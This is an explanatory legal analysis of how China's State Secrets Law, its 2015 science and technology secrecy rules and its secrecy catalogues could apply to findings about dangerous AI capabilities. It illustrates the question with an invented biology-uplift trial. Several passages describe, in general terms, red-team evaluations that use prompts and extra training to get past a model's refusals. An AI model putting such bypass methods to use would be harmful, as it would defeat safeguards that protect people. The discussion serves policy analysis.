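# Could China classify findings about dangerous AI capabilities? Science and technology secrecy rules and the sharing of AI risk information

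## What is a state secret in China, and what is a dangerous capability finding?

China keeps some information secret by law, including some information about science and technology. The statute is the Law on Guarding State Secrets (State Secrets Law), which China's legislature passed in 1988 and revised in 2010 and again on 27 February 2024. The 2024 revision took effect on 1 May that year. JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法（仮訳）* (2026), a Japanese translation from Japan's trade promotion agency, last updated in March 2026, still lists that revision as the latest.

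AI companies and government institutes test whether AI systems can help people build weapons or break into computer networks. A capability finding is a result about what a system can do, together with the methods, data and outputs that support it. Governments and researchers in other countries have good reason to want such findings, because people there may be using the same model. Whether China could lawfully withhold them depends first on how the State Secrets Law defines a secret.

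### The definition

Under Article 2, a state secret is a matter that bears on national security and interests, that an authority has designated by legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. An English text of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) uses the phrase "a vital bearing", but the Chinese text has no word for "vital". In a side-by-side comparison by NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, the 2010 law, the 2023 draft and the 2024 law all use the verb 关系, which means "to concern" or "to bear on".

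Besides a link to the country's security and interests, Article 13 requires that a leak may damage them in politics, the economy, defence, foreign affairs or similar fields. Possible damage is enough, and damage to an interest counts as well as damage to security, so the loss of an industrial lead could qualify. Danger to other countries counts only if it also affects China. The law firm WilmerHale, in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, objects that the broad definition gives the government discretion over whom to prosecute and makes compliance hard for businesses. This criticism is fair if the link to security and interests is considered alone.

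The designation requirement narrows what counts as a state secret, at least on paper. Dangerous information becomes a state secret only if a state organ or a unit (单位, the general Chinese word for an institute, university, company or other employer) decides that it is one and sets its level, its period and its permitted readers. But under Article 13, officials "should" designate a matter that meets the test. This wording is mandatory, and the law does not leave them free to weigh openness against secrecy case by case.

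Article 21 limits access to the smallest group that the work requires, naming individuals where possible. Anyone outside that group who needs the information for work must get approval first. Each secret also has a secrecy period or, where no period can be set, a condition for release. Secrecy ends automatically when the period expires, unless the body that designated the secret, or that body's superior, has extended the period beforehand. Under Article 20, formal publication by the responsible organ also counts as declassification.

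Information that is already public does not fit this definition. In March 2025, China's National Administration of State Secrets Protection issued the *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025) (the 2025 Designation Rules), which therefore bar officials from designating as secret anything that is already lawfully public or anything whose readership they cannot control.

### Levels and periods

Article 14 sorts state secrets by the harm that a leak would cause, and Article 20 attaches a usual maximum period to each level.

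| Level | Chinese | Harm to national security and interests if leaked | Usual maximum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | 绝密 | Especially serious | 30 years |
| Highly secret | 机密 | Serious | 20 years |
| Secret | 秘密 | Harm, without further qualification | 10 years |

English names for the levels vary, so a reader who sees "secret" in an English document has to check which Chinese term it translates. The English text of the National People's Congress law quoted earlier uses "secret" for the middle level and "confidential" for the lowest.

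The law contains no measure of "serious". Officials take the level from sector lists, which also affect how long an item stays secret. The limits of 30, 20 and 10 years apply "unless otherwise provided", and under the 2025 Designation Rules a sector list may make an item secret for the long term, with no fixed end. If a document is marked with a level but no period, and nobody has notified its readers of one in writing, the maximum for its level applies. Even the 10-year limit for the lowest level is long for AI. A finding from 2026 could stay secret until 2036, when few people will be running the model it describes.

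### The seven categories

Article 13 names seven fields in which state secrets can arise:

1. major policy decisions on state affairs;
2. national defence and the activities of the armed forces;
3. diplomacy and foreign affairs, including secrets that China has promised another party to keep;
4. economic and social development;
5. science and technology;
6. activities to protect national security and to investigate crime;
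7. other matters that the state secrecy authority determines.

The secrets of political parties count too, if they meet the same test.

A result about an AI system fits most naturally in the fifth category. A state secret in a scientific or technological plan, programme, project or result is a science and technology secret (国家科学技术秘密), which has separate rules and a separate harm test. But capability findings can fall into more than one category. An army laboratory's test of a model would fall under the second, and work that the security services commissioned could fall under the sixth.

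Each of the first six entries on the list refers to the "secret matters" within a field, so a finding is not a state secret merely because it concerns science and technology. The seventh entry is open-ended, so the absence of AI from the other six does not mean that AI findings cannot be classified.

### Institutions and legal texts

Three bodies matter most for science and technology secrecy. The Central Secrecy Commission, the Communist Party's leadership body for secrecy work, sets strategy and coordinates major matters across the country. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection, the state secrecy authority, oversees secrecy work nationwide and also serves as the Commission's office. In 2015, the authority and the Ministry of Science and Technology, which handles research policy, jointly issued the main rules on science and technology secrets.

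Article 3 puts the Party body in charge of leadership, strategy and coordination, while other articles leave the designation of particular matters to the organs and units that produce them. WilmerHale describes the body as in charge of determining what constitutes a state secret, which is more specific than Article 3. The Party leadership can presumably intervene when it wants to, but designation ordinarily starts much lower down.

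The rules are ranked, and a lower-ranking text may not contradict a higher one. The State Secrets Law ranks highest, followed by the implementing regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet. These regulations, the *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), have 74 articles. Premier Li Qiang signed the revised version on 10 July 2024, and it took effect on 1 September. Ministry rules rank below these, and two sets bear directly on capability findings: the Provisions on Scientific and Technological Confidentiality of 16 November 2015 (the 2015 Provisions) and the 2025 Designation Rules, in force since 1 May 2025. When the authority issued the 2025 rules, it repealed two older sets, one from 2014 on designation and one from 2017 on sector lists. It did not repeal the 2015 Provisions, which are more than eight years older than the current State Secrets Law.

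The lowest-ranking texts are the sector lists, called secrecy catalogues (保密事项范围). The state secrecy authority writes them alone or with the central department for the sector, and the Central Military Commission writes the military ones. A catalogue must give each item's name, secrecy level, secrecy period and permitted readers, and the level of body that produces it. Under the 2025 Designation Rules, officials create, change and lift secrets on the basis of the catalogues, so these low-ranking texts largely determine what is secret. They are also the hardest to get access to, because the law requires publication only "within the relevant scope", which need not include the public.

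### What the 2024 revision changed

The 2024 revision did not change the definition of a state secret, the seven categories, the classification levels or the maximum periods, as NPC Observer's comparison shows. China Justice Observer's *China Revises State Secrets Protection Law* lists automatic expiry among the highlights, but that rule was already in the 2010 text.

Much of what did change concerns control and procedure. The law now explicitly states that the Party leads secrecy work. Catalogues must follow principles of necessity and reasonableness. Organs must review their secrets every year, whereas the old law said only "regularly", and they may mark the exact part of a document that is secret, its secrecy point (密点). A new article covers data that become secret only when combined, which could matter for test results that look harmless individually. Another extends protection to work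 secrets, which are official information that falls below the threshold of a state secret but would still do some harm if leaked.

The revised Article 8 requires "organs and units" to appoint someone responsible for secrecy, and Article 7 defines these as state organs and units involved with state secrets. WilmerHale reads the requirement more broadly than the text, as applying to every organisation in China, including private and foreign firms. The general duty to keep secrets, in Article 5, does apply to every enterprise and citizen.

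The official reasons for the revision were broad. In Xinhua's *Revision of Law on Guarding State Secrets responds to needs of the times* (2024), an official of the state secrecy authority cited profound changes in domestic and international conditions. An official account on the Mengcheng County government's website, *新修订《中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法》自2024年5月1日起施行* (2024), lists AI among several new technologies that make it more urgent for China to develop its own means of protecting secrets, but it does not treat knowledge about AI as something to classify.

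Northwest A&F University's unsigned commentary *加强保密法治建设 筑牢新时代国家秘密安全防线* (2026) goes further, saying that secrecy work should reach wherever national security reaches. That would include AI once officials treat it as a security matter. The commentary warns that withholding what ought to be public also damages the state and the people. Both statements are policy language and bind no one, but an official could quote either in a dispute over a capability finding.

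### Six parts of a capability finding

Asking whether a "finding" is secret means asking about several things at once, which an invented example can help separate. Suppose a state laboratory in China tests an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The laboratory recruits 80 volunteers without scientific training and asks each to write a plan for a harmless biological task that stands in for dangerous work. Forty may use the model and a search engine, and the other forty may use only the search engine. Specialists who do not know which group each plan came from judge whether it would succeed. They pass 18 plans from the group with the model and 8 from the other group. The testers then ask the model about the dangerous work itself, look for ways around its refusals, and file the answers. Finally, engineers retrain the model to withhold this help and repeat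 the trial with new volunteers.

The headline conclusion is that the model gives beginners substantial help in planning dangerous biological work. This conclusion contains no instructions, but an ill-intentioned reader learns from it that the model is worth trying, and a foreign government learns that it faces a risk.

The score quantifies the conclusion. With the model, 45 per cent of plans passed, compared with 20 per cent without it. The difference of 25 percentage points is the uplift, meaning the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task with an AI system's help compared with other available tools. Because each group had only forty people, the difference is uncertain (a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 45 points), and an outsider can calculate that uncertainty only if the laboratory discloses the group sizes along with the percentages.

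That detail belongs to the test method, which consists of the task, the choice of volunteers, the comparison group and the grading. Other laboratories need it to repeat the trial or to compare their own models. Most of it is ordinary experimental design, but if the graders work from a key of correct answers to dangerous questions, the key is as hazardous as anything the model wrote.

A finding can also include the prompts and techniques that drew out the ability, such as wordings that get past the model's refusals or extra training that removes them. How long these stay dangerous depends on how the developer released the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a prompt once it knows about it, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so a technique that works on them will keep working.

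The harmful output is the text the model produced about the dangerous work. The same text would be just as risky if a human specialist had written it, and rules on weapons knowledge could cover it whatever its origin.

The last part of the finding is the remedy, which in this example is the retraining and the evidence that it worked. Other developers could use it to protect their own models, so this is the most useful part to share. But an attacker can also learn from a precise description what the defence covers and, from what is left out, what it misses.

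Chinese law allows such distinctions through secrecy points. Under Article 31 of the 2025 Designation Rules, a unit should mark the secrecy points of a classified research project wherever it can identify them. If the points differ in level or period, the whole matter takes the highest level and the longest period among them. If the hypothetical laboratory had designated the harmful output as top secret for 30 years and the score as secret for ten, a file containing both would be top secret for 30 years.

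## What do the 2015 Provisions allow to be made secret?

China has had separate rules for science and technology secrets since 1981. The current rules, the 2015 Provisions, replaced a 1995 version and were signed by the minister of science and technology and the head of the state secrecy authority. They do not mention AI, so whether a capability finding can become a science and technology secret depends on general wording written before today's AI systems existed.

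### Are the Provisions still in force?

The 2015 Provisions are probably still in force and unamended. The ministry records later changes to its rules under their titles, and a copy of the Provisions in the ministry's official layout shows only the original date there. By comparison, its rules on research misconduct, the *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定* (2020), show a revision of 6 February 2026, and its rules on science prizes, the *国家科学技术奖励条例实施细则* (1999), list revisions in 2004, 2008 and 2025. The copy of the Provisions could be out of date, so this evidence is not conclusive. But the state secrecy authority left the Provisions in place when it repealed older rules in 2025, and no amendment or replacement had come to light by October 2026.

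However, China's legislature or cabinet has since 2015 revised all three of the higher-ranking texts that Article 1 names as the basis for the Provisions: the State Secrets Law, its implementing regulations and the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. The science and technology law changed in December 2021, according to CSET's *Law on the Progress of Science and Technology* (2022), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. If any article of the Provisions now conflicts with these texts, the texts prevail. The harm test discussed below seems unaffected, because it rests on the general definition of a state secret, which the 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law kept.

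### Plans, programmes, projects and results

Under Article 2, a science and technology secret is a matter in scientific and technological plans, programmes, projects or results (规划、计划、项目及成果) that also meets the general definition of a state secret. A finding about an AI system must therefore fall within one of these four categories to qualify.

The first two mostly concern government planning. The science ministry's 2001 rules on national programmes (*国家科技计划管理暂行规定*) defined a national programme as research and related activity that government departments organise and carry out, with central funding or under state policy guidance. A state programme for testing AI models would fit this definition, but an individual test would more naturally count as a project.

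The Provisions do not define "project". If a ministry had commissioned the hypothetical trial described earlier, the method, the answers and the score would all be matters in a project, whether or not the score also counted as a "result". Secrecy could begin before the trial, because Article 17 requires organs and units to handle secrecy designation when they approve a project, as well as when they evaluate its results and accept the finished work.

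A company that tests its own model before release is a harder case. Article 2 does not limit "projects" to state-funded ones, so the test might count as one. Otherwise the finding would have to be a "result", which may not fit because the Chinese word, 成果, suggests an achievement. The ordinary word for the outcome of an experiment is 结果. CSET translates 成果 as "achievements" in the science and technology law, where the articles on applied research are about putting these achievements to practical use.

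Some legal texts support a narrow reading. China's Supreme People's Court defines a scientific and technological result as a technical solution for a product, process, material or the like, and gives patents, software and plant varieties as examples. Ma Zhengdong of the Chinese law firm Guantao cites this definition in *科技成果保密合规及判例浅析*, a note on secrecy and research results. A new way of retraining a model to withhold dangerous help would be a technical solution, but the trial's score alone would not. Article 15 of the Provisions also fits the narrow reading. Before an individual submits a result for designation, someone must confirm that it is "mature and reliable", a phrase people usually use for a technology.

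But the court wrote its definition for disputes over technology contracts, and the history of the secrecy rules supports a wider one. The 1995 rules, in JETRO's Japanese translation (*科学技術秘密保護規定*), expressly exclude the results of pure basic theoretical research. That exclusion would have been pointless if only technical solutions counted as results. Rules on foreign exchanges that Southwest Jiaotong University has posted (*对外科技交流保密提醒制度*) also refer broadly to "research results and their uses" as matters that may involve state secrets.

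A standard for marking research reports, the *科技报告保密等级代码与标识* on the science ministry's website, supports the same conclusion. It covers reports on the outcomes of research, tests and appraisals, whether positive or negative, and provides markings for all three levels of state secret. This shows that officials expect some test reports to contain state secrets, though it does not settle what 成果 means in Article 2.

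The wider reading is therefore better, though a company could reasonably contest it. Even if the company won, the finding could still be a state secret under another category of the State Secrets Law.

### Four kinds of harm

Article 9 requires that the matter bear on national security and interests and that a leak may have at least one of four consequences:

1. weakening the country's defence and public security capacity;
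2. lowering the international competitiveness of the country's science and technology;
3. constraining long-term economic and social development;
4. damaging the country's reputation, rights and interests, or foreign relations.

One is enough. As under the State Secrets Law, the harm only has to be possible, and designation is then mandatory.

The first harm concerns the work of the police as well as the army, because "public security" here (治安) means maintaining public order. Tests of whether a model helps people make weapons would involve this harm most directly, and a later section discusses them.

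The other three need not involve weapons or any other danger. Suppose engineers find that a Chinese model is unusually good at designing computer chips, and work out which instructions bring the ability out. If this leaked, foreign competitors could copy the method, and an official could call that a loss of competitiveness even though nobody would be hurt. Article 9 sets no minimum size for the loss, but it refers to the competitiveness of the country's science and technology, so a loss that affected only one firm's sales should not be enough.

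The third harm could occur if a test showed that models trained on Chinese chips fail at a task that matters to industry, and the result leaked. A foreign government could use the result to decide which chips to keep out of China, which might hold back development for years. The words "long-term" exclude brief setbacks, but officials still have to forecast the effects of a leak, and such forecasts are hard to disprove.

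The fourth harm is the broadest because even an accurate and harmless report can damage a reputation. If a state institute found that a Chinese model popular abroad gave bad medical advice, publishing the finding would help the model's users but might embarrass China. It could also hurt foreign relations if another government complained. Article 9 has no exception for findings that would benefit the public, in China or elsewhere.

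Taken alone, the four harms could justify secrecy for almost any important finding about a leading Chinese model, but several other rules limit what officials can designate. Under Article 4 of the 2025 Designation Rules, officials must keep designation minimal and precise, and they must base it on the secrecy catalogues. Article 9 of the 2015 Provisions leaves the detailed scope of science and technology secrets to a catalogue that the state secrecy authority draws up with the science ministry. An official who designated a finding only because it might embarrass the country, with no catalogue item to cite, would have a weak case under the 2025 rules.

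### What officials may not classify

Article 11 sets out four exclusions. They are prohibitions, and they apply even where a leak would cause one of the four harms.

The first exclusion covers matters that are already public "at home or abroad". The Chinese phrase, 国内外, has no word for "and" or "or", so a strict official might require publication in both places. The 1995 version makes that reading unlikely, because it required only publication abroad. If a foreign institute had already publicly reported the same uplift for the same model, officials should not be able to designate a Chinese laboratory's matching conclusion as secret. The exclusion would not cover the laboratory's own prompts and records, which would still be unpublished.

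Article 11 also lacks a condition found in the 2025 Designation Rules, which exempt information from designation only if it is *lawfully* public. After an unauthorised leak, a researcher could argue from the Provisions that the matter was public, while an official could rely on the newer rules to designate it as secret anyway.

Under the second exclusion, officials may not designate a matter as secret if they would struggle to control who knows it. This seems to apply to findings about open-weight models, because anyone with the model and enough skill can repeat the test. An official could argue that the exclusion concerns the laboratory's file, which is easy to control, and that a rival who repeats the work has made a separate discovery. Both readings fit the text. The argument for exclusion is stronger for a simple conclusion that many people could reach in an afternoon than for a result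 that took specialists months.

The third exclusion limits Article 9 the most. It covers matters that both lack international competitiveness and have no bearing on defence or public security capacity. Suppose an embassy's outdated chatbot gives visa applicants false information. A report on this could harm the country's reputation, which is enough for secrecy under Article 9, but it has no competitive value and does not concern defence or public security. Under Article 11, it therefore cannot be a science and technology secret, although officials might try to protect it as a diplomatic one.

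For more advanced systems, how often the exclusion applies depends on whether officials assess the competitiveness of the finding or of the model. The term "international competitiveness" fits a technology more naturally than a fact about its dangers. If officials assess the finding alone, many safety results have no international competitiveness, so the exclusion can cover them. If they assess the model, every finding about a leading Chinese system counts as having some, and the exclusion hardly ever applies. The exclusion doesn't cover findings that bear on defence or public security.

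The last exclusion is for traditional crafts that have already spread or that depend on local natural conditions. It has no application to AI.

Higher-ranking laws and regulations also limit what can be made secret under the Provisions. Article 4 of the State Secrets Law mandates disclosure of matters that laws and administrative regulations require to be public, and Article 5 of the State Council's implementing regulations forbids organs and units to designate such matters as secret. If a Chinese law required developers to publish their safety tests, the parts covered by that requirement therefore could not be classified under the Provisions.

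### Secrecy levels and core content

The Provisions use the same three levels of secrecy as the State Secrets Law. Article 10 adds a presumption that science and technology should not be top secret unless a leak would do especially serious harm to national security and interests. The State Secrets Law already defines top secret this way, so the presumption adds no separate test and serves mainly as an instruction to officials to start from the lower levels. Under Article 39, a top secret matter cannot receive even a secret patent, while matters at the other two levels can, with approval from the body that designated them.

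Research reports can also be restricted without being state secrets. The standard for marking reports includes a "restricted" level (限制级), used to temporarily limit the circulation of technical know-how or sensitive information. A laboratory that could not justify classifying a capability finding as a state secret might still mark it "restricted".

Article 18 requires officials who designate a science and technology secret to state its name, level, period, permitted readers and core content (保密要点). Core content is the information that must be kept safe, much like the secrecy points in the newer rules. Article 19 lists six kinds of core content. The list was not written with AI in mind, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

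| Core content under Article 19 | Part of a capability finding that could fit |
|---|---|
| Strategies, policies and special programmes unsuited to publication | A government plan for which models to test |
| Aims, technical route and process of a classified project | The test method |
| Resources, species, articles, data and information in sensitive fields | The harmful output, the test data and perhaps the score |
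| Key technical know-how, parameters and processes | Prompts that draw out the ability, and the remedy |
| Secret uses of a scientific or technological result | A plan to use the ability, for example in intelligence work |
| Other core information whose leak would harm national security and interests | Anything else, including the headline conclusion |

Two of the terms are ambiguous. Article 19 does not define a "sensitive field", so officials could apply it to biology, computer security or all of AI. In 2015, "parameters" (参数) presumably meant the settings of an industrial process, but Chinese engineers also use the word for the numbers an AI model learns in training. A literal reader could therefore count an unreleased model's parameters as core content.

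Officials could still use the list to divide a finding, naming the prompts and the harmful output as core content and leaving out the conclusion that the model is dangerous. However, the sixth entry also allows them to include that conclusion.

### When secrecy ends early

Secrecy usually expires automatically, but Article 21 requires a matter to be declassified early in any of three situations: it has already spread and this cannot be remedied; a change in the law or the catalogue means it no longer qualifies as secret; or publishing it would not harm national security and interests.

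The first of these matters most for AI, where several laboratories may test the same model within weeks. Suppose a Chinese institute designates a finding as secret, and a foreign university then publishes the same finding. The information has spread, and China cannot recall it. But under Article 21, the body that designated the secret, or its superior, still has to decide whether to release it, and the article sets no deadline. Until that decision is made, the institute's staff must keep the finding secret even though it has been published abroad.

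Officials could also decide that only part of the matter has spread. If the foreign paper reported the score but not the prompts, for example, the institute could release the score and keep the prompts secret. If the news substantially reduces the harm that a leak would do but does not eliminate it, Article 20 requires the body to change the secrecy level, the secrecy period or who may read the material.

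### Defence science

Article 41 leaves secrecy in defence science and technology to the rules of unnamed "relevant departments". If those rules govern a test, the researchers responsible for it may be unable to rely on the exclusions in Article 11 or the presumption against top-secret classification, though the State Secrets Law would still apply.

Article 41 applies to secrecy management "involving" (涉及) defence science and technology, but it is unclear how much that covers. It plainly covers an army laboratory's test of a model for military use. A civilian university's test might also "involve" defence science if the test questions concerned a weapon, even if the university only wanted to make the model safer.

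### What changed from the 1995 version

The 1995 rules, as JETRO translates them, had a similar structure but were more concerned with protecting China's technological lead.

| Point | 1995 version | 2015 Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Five, of which three concern how advanced, unique or competitive Chinese technology is | Four, with one on competitiveness and a new one on long-term development |
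| Basis for the level | Mainly how advanced the technology is and what it does for defence or the economy | The damage that a leak could do |
| Pure basic theory | Excluded | No exclusion |
| Matters whose readership is hard to control | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Early release | Five grounds, including likely success by foreign researchers and technology obtainable from public products | Three grounds |
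| Defence science | Separate rules where defence is the sole or main purpose | Separate rules for anything "involving" defence science |

The 2015 Provisions make it easier to classify a danger, because officials now need only judge what harm a leak could do when they set the level of secrecy. Under the 1995 version, a technology generally had to reach an advanced international standard to qualify even for the lowest level, unless it concerned defence and public security or was a valuable traditional craft. Officials would have struggled to find a level for the discovery that an ordinary chatbot gives harmful advice, because such a finding is not a technological advance.

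The 2015 Provisions dropped some of the earlier grounds for early release. The 1995 version required officials to lift secrecy if foreign researchers might soon succeed in the same work, or if people could get the technology from a product already on the market. Either ground could have applied to a finding about an AI model that anyone can download. A researcher who wanted such a finding released today would have to persuade the classifying body either that it had spread and this could not be remedied, or that publishing it would do no harm.

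## How do the secrecy catalogues work, and does any of them mention AI?

The secrecy catalogues largely determine how far officials can use the broad harms listed in the 2015 Provisions to classify findings. The only current catalogue whose text had been found by October 2026 covers surveying and mapping, and none of its printed entries mentions AI.

### Who writes a catalogue, and what does it contain?

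Since the 2024 revision, Article 15 of the State Secrets Law has allowed the state secrecy authority to write a catalogue either alone or with the central department for the sector. The 2010 version required the authority to work with the foreign affairs, public security, state security and other central bodies. The authority could now write a catalogue on AI without first settling which ministry is responsible for it.

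Article 8 of the 2025 Designation Rules requires the writers of a catalogue to assess the need for secrecy scientifically and to consult the organs and units concerned, along with experts from the sector. It does not mention consulting the public. When the authority and a department write a catalogue together, the heads of both must sign it.

Each catalogue has two parts. The general text (正文) describes in broad terms what is secret in the sector, and the list (目录) names particular items and gives the details an official needs to mark a document. Under Article 27, the official must use the secrecy level given in the list and may not exceed its maximum secrecy period. The permitted readers and the level of the body that produced the secret must also fit the list. If a different kind of body than the list specifies produced it and secrecy is necessary, a superior body has to decide.

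This gives a laboratory little discretion. If an entry classified a type of test result as "highly secret", a laboratory could not downgrade it to "secret" so that more colleagues could see it. If the entry made the result secret for the long term, the laboratory could release it only with approval from the central body that wrote the catalogue, which has 30 days to answer.

Catalogue entries can be general, so each organ or unit with the power to designate secrets uses them to draw up its own table of secret items (国家秘密事项一览表). Under Article 10, the table draws on the catalogues of the unit's own sector and related sectors, and lists the specific secrets the unit produces and the department or post responsible for producing each one. An AI laboratory's table could therefore list tests of language models even if the corresponding catalogue entry mentioned only "key technical parameters". Searching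 the national catalogues for "artificial intelligence" would not reveal such an item.

All of this concerns original designation. When officials work from a matter that is already secret, they use its secrecy level and period instead.

### Can outsiders read the catalogues?

Officials need not publish a catalogue to outsiders. If its contents are state secrets, Article 8 of the 2025 Designation Rules requires its writers to classify it, with a secrecy level and period like any other secret. The surveying catalogue's last article sets a lighter restriction, requiring officials to handle it as a work secret, but government websites, including the Foreign Ministry's, carry copies with three of the 26 entries withheld.

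A company may therefore have to protect a secret without being able to read the catalogue entry that makes it secret. Anyone who receives a document can tell from its marking whether it is secret, but someone who produces a new finding has no marking to go by.

In a leak case, investigators can ask the secrecy authorities to appraise whether the information was a state secret. Under Article 63 of the implementing regulations, the authorities base the appraisal on secrecy laws, regulations, the catalogues and similar material, and have 30 days to complete it, extendable by another 30. A researcher might not learn of a catalogue entry until then. Since a state secret is by definition something an authority has designated, the appraisal should in principle confirm an earlier decision rather than make a new one, but Article 63 does not state this explicitly.

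### The surveying and mapping catalogue

The Ministry of Natural Resources and the state secrecy authority issued the surveying catalogue, the *测绘地理信息管理工作国家秘密范围的规定* (2020), on 18 June 2020. It took effect on 1 July and replaced a version from December 2003.

The general text has five short articles. Article 2 sorts secrets into levels by the harm a leak would do, mainly to territorial sovereignty, maritime rights, military facilities and the country's defences. Information also qualifies for the lowest level if a leak would damage China's core surveying technology or the protection of intellectual property. Article 3 leaves other sectors' secrets to those sectors' own catalogues.

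The list has 26 numbered items, of which 23 are printed in full. Ten of these are classified as highly secret and 13 as secret. All but one of the 23 are classified for the long term, so the usual limits of 20 years for highly secret items and 10 years for secret items do not apply to them.

Many items have numerical thresholds. One part of Item 2, for example, covers the parameters for converting positions between the national coordinate system and an independent local one, but only if the conversion is accurate to better than ±10 centimetres.

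Other thresholds concern quantity. Item 22 applies to images corrected to match a map that show land outside military zones, if they show details smaller than half a metre and cover a continuous area of more than 25 square kilometres. Two adjoining images of 15 square kilometres each would be below the limit, but joining them would produce a 30-square-kilometre image, which is secret.

Item 3, the closest to computing, covers the algorithms and parameters of state-approved techniques for processing geographic information to protect secrets. These are classified as highly secret, and only custodians of survey data approved by the Ministry of Natural Resources may know them. The item concerns one specialised kind of technique, so it does not support treating AI algorithms in general as secret.

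Item 11 specifies no measurement. It covers survey results that show the government's position on sensitive and disputed areas, as well as important geographic data whose leak would have a major effect on national interests, social stability or ethnic unity. Officials applying it have to forecast the effects of a leak, as they do under the four harms of the 2015 Provisions. Information covered by this item stays secret until it is published.

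Items 12 and 26 cover unlisted results that are comparable to the listed ones in content, accuracy and extent. Under a note to the list, the ministry and the state secrecy authority set the standard for what is comparable, after consulting the military's Joint Staff Department. A surveyor therefore can't decide alone that an unlisted map is comparable.

Another note makes units with an official surveying qualification responsible for marking the listed results, and they do not need to apply for separate authority to do so. An AI catalogue could similarly make developers responsible for marking their own test results.

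Items 1, 4 and 13 appear only as "omitted" (略), without even a secrecy level. The list runs from the more serious items to the less serious, so their positions suggest their levels. Item 1 is probably top secret, because the general text provides for top secret matters but no printed item is top secret. Item 4 is probably highly secret, because it stands between two highly secret items. Item 13 comes just after the catch-all for the highly secret group, so it is probably the first item in the secret group. Nothing indicates what any of the three covers.

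### What could an AI entry look like?

The entries in the right-hand column below are invented. They adapt the forms of entries in the surveying list to findings about AI capabilities, and are not evidence that any such entry exists.

| Form in the surveying list | Invented AI entry |
|---|---|
| Precision threshold (item 2) | Test results showing that a model raises beginners' success at a listed dangerous task by more than 20 percentage points |
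| Quantity threshold (item 22) | Collections of more than 1,000 harmful answers |
| Algorithms and parameters (item 3) | Methods and settings for removing a model's refusals |
| Expected consequence (item 11) | Test results whose leak would have a major effect on social stability |
| Comparable results (items 12 and 26) | Other test results of comparable danger |
| "Omitted" (items 1, 4 and 13) | No visible wording |

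A threshold for uplift would be harder to apply than one for coordinates. Surveyors can check a conversion against points with known positions, and a second team should find much the same error. In the hypothetical biology trial described earlier, the measured uplift was 25 percentage points, but the rough confidence interval ran from 5 to 45, so the laboratory could not tell whether the true figure was above 20. Another laboratory might test the same model with more experienced volunteers and measure 15 points, and it would then be free to publish.

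A catalogue entry could avoid this problem by naming particular tasks or by describing the expected consequences of a leak. Laboratories would find named tasks easier to follow, but anyone who read the list would learn which tasks the government considers dangerous, which is a reason to keep the list secret. An entry based on consequences would reveal less but give officials much more room for judgement.

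### Which catalogues mention AI?

Article 9 of the 2015 Provisions calls for a separate science and technology catalogue, which would be the natural place for an entry on AI capabilities. Two searches turned up no text of this catalogue. Articles 20 and 21 are written on the expectation that officials will revise it from time to time, but the Provisions don't show whether they ever issued it.

| Sector | Public text | Is AI mentioned? |
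|---|---|---|
| Surveying and mapping | General text and 23 of 26 items | Not in the printed items |
| Science and technology | None found; the 2015 Provisions only promise it | Unknown |
| Cyberspace | None found | Unknown |
| Public security | None found | Unknown |
| Industry and information technology | Not yet searched for | Unknown |
| Health | Not yet searched for | Unknown |
| Biosecurity | Not yet searched for | Unknown |

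The results for cyberspace and public security come from one search each, so a longer search might find something. A public security catalogue very probably exists, because the 2010 version of the State Secrets Law named the public security authorities among the bodies that help write catalogues.

Chinese officials have been willing to publish some rules on what is secret in particular scientific fields. The Ministry of Agriculture's *农业科学技术保密规定*, on agricultural science and technology, has a chapter on the scope and levels of secrets and is in a database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The rules must date from 2018 or earlier, because the ministry changed its name that year, and they are not a catalogue in the present two-part form.

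The unseen catalogues may or may not include AI. Even a catalogue that never mentions AI could cover part of a finding. Item 25 of the surveying list, for example, makes secret the names and coordinates of important economic facilities connected with national security, if the coordinates are accurate to 10 metres or better. Suppose a laboratory found that a model could locate such facilities from ordinary photographs, and its test file listed a hundred of them with their names and correct positions. Item 25 could cover those entries, but it would not cover the conclusion that the model has this ability.

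The laboratory would still not be an expected source of such secrets, because the list's notes mention only qualified surveying units and the military. Under Article 27 of the 2025 Designation Rules, a superior body would therefore have to decide whether to designate the positions as secret.

### What happens when no entry fits?

The rules appear to conflict when a laboratory discovers a dangerous capability that no catalogue covers. Article 9 of the 2015 Provisions requires officials to designate a scientific matter as secret if a leak may cause one of the listed harms, and the State Secrets Law has a similar requirement. But Article 6 of the 2025 Designation Rules makes the catalogues the basis for designation, and officials would have no catalogue entry to use.

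One way to reconcile the rules is to read the harms as instructions to the people who write catalogues. Harm would then determine what goes into a catalogue, and the catalogue would determine what officials may mark as secret. An older text, the *Measures for the Implementation of the Law on the Protection of State Secrets*, supports this reading. It is available in a partial translation by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body. Under Article 4, a matter whose leak would cause one of several harms "shall be brought within the scope of a state secret". This wording resembles the 2010 law's long name for a catalogue, "the specific scope of state secrets and their levels". But the reading is hard to square with Article 9 of the 2015 Provisions, which requires designation directly and not just a new catalogue entry.

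The implementing regulations, which rank above both sets of ministry rules, deal with the problem more clearly. Article 25 covers an unclear matter that meets the requirements of the State Secrets Law but is not in a catalogue. It sets out this procedure:

1. The organ or unit proposes a level, a period and permitted readers, and starts protecting the matter accordingly.
2. It reports the matter within 10 working days of making the proposal. Proposals for top secret status go to the national secrecy authority, and so do all proposals from central state organs. Other proposals go to the provincial authority.
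3. The authority decides within 10 working days of receiving the report. A provincial authority must also report its decision to the national one.

For a provincial university, the procedure should take about four weeks if everyone meets the deadlines, and the finding would be protected throughout. Article 25 does not specify what happens to the finding if the authority misses its deadline.

Officials can therefore make a finding secret even if no catalogue mentions it. Without an entry, a laboratory cannot complete an original designation by itself, but the secrecy authority can still approve one. This means the catalogues do less than they seemed to do to limit secrecy based on the broad harms in the 2015 Provisions. An official who fears that a report will embarrass China but has no entry to cite can refer the question to a higher authority.

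The authority still has to apply the legal definition and the exclusions. Article 29 of the 2025 Designation Rules forbids designating matters as secret if the public needs to know about them widely. If a test showed that a medical chatbot used in thousands of clinics recommended dangerous doses, a researcher could argue that doctors and patients needed the result. The argument would be weaker for the exact prompts that make a model give weapons advice, since most people don't need those prompts to protect themselves.

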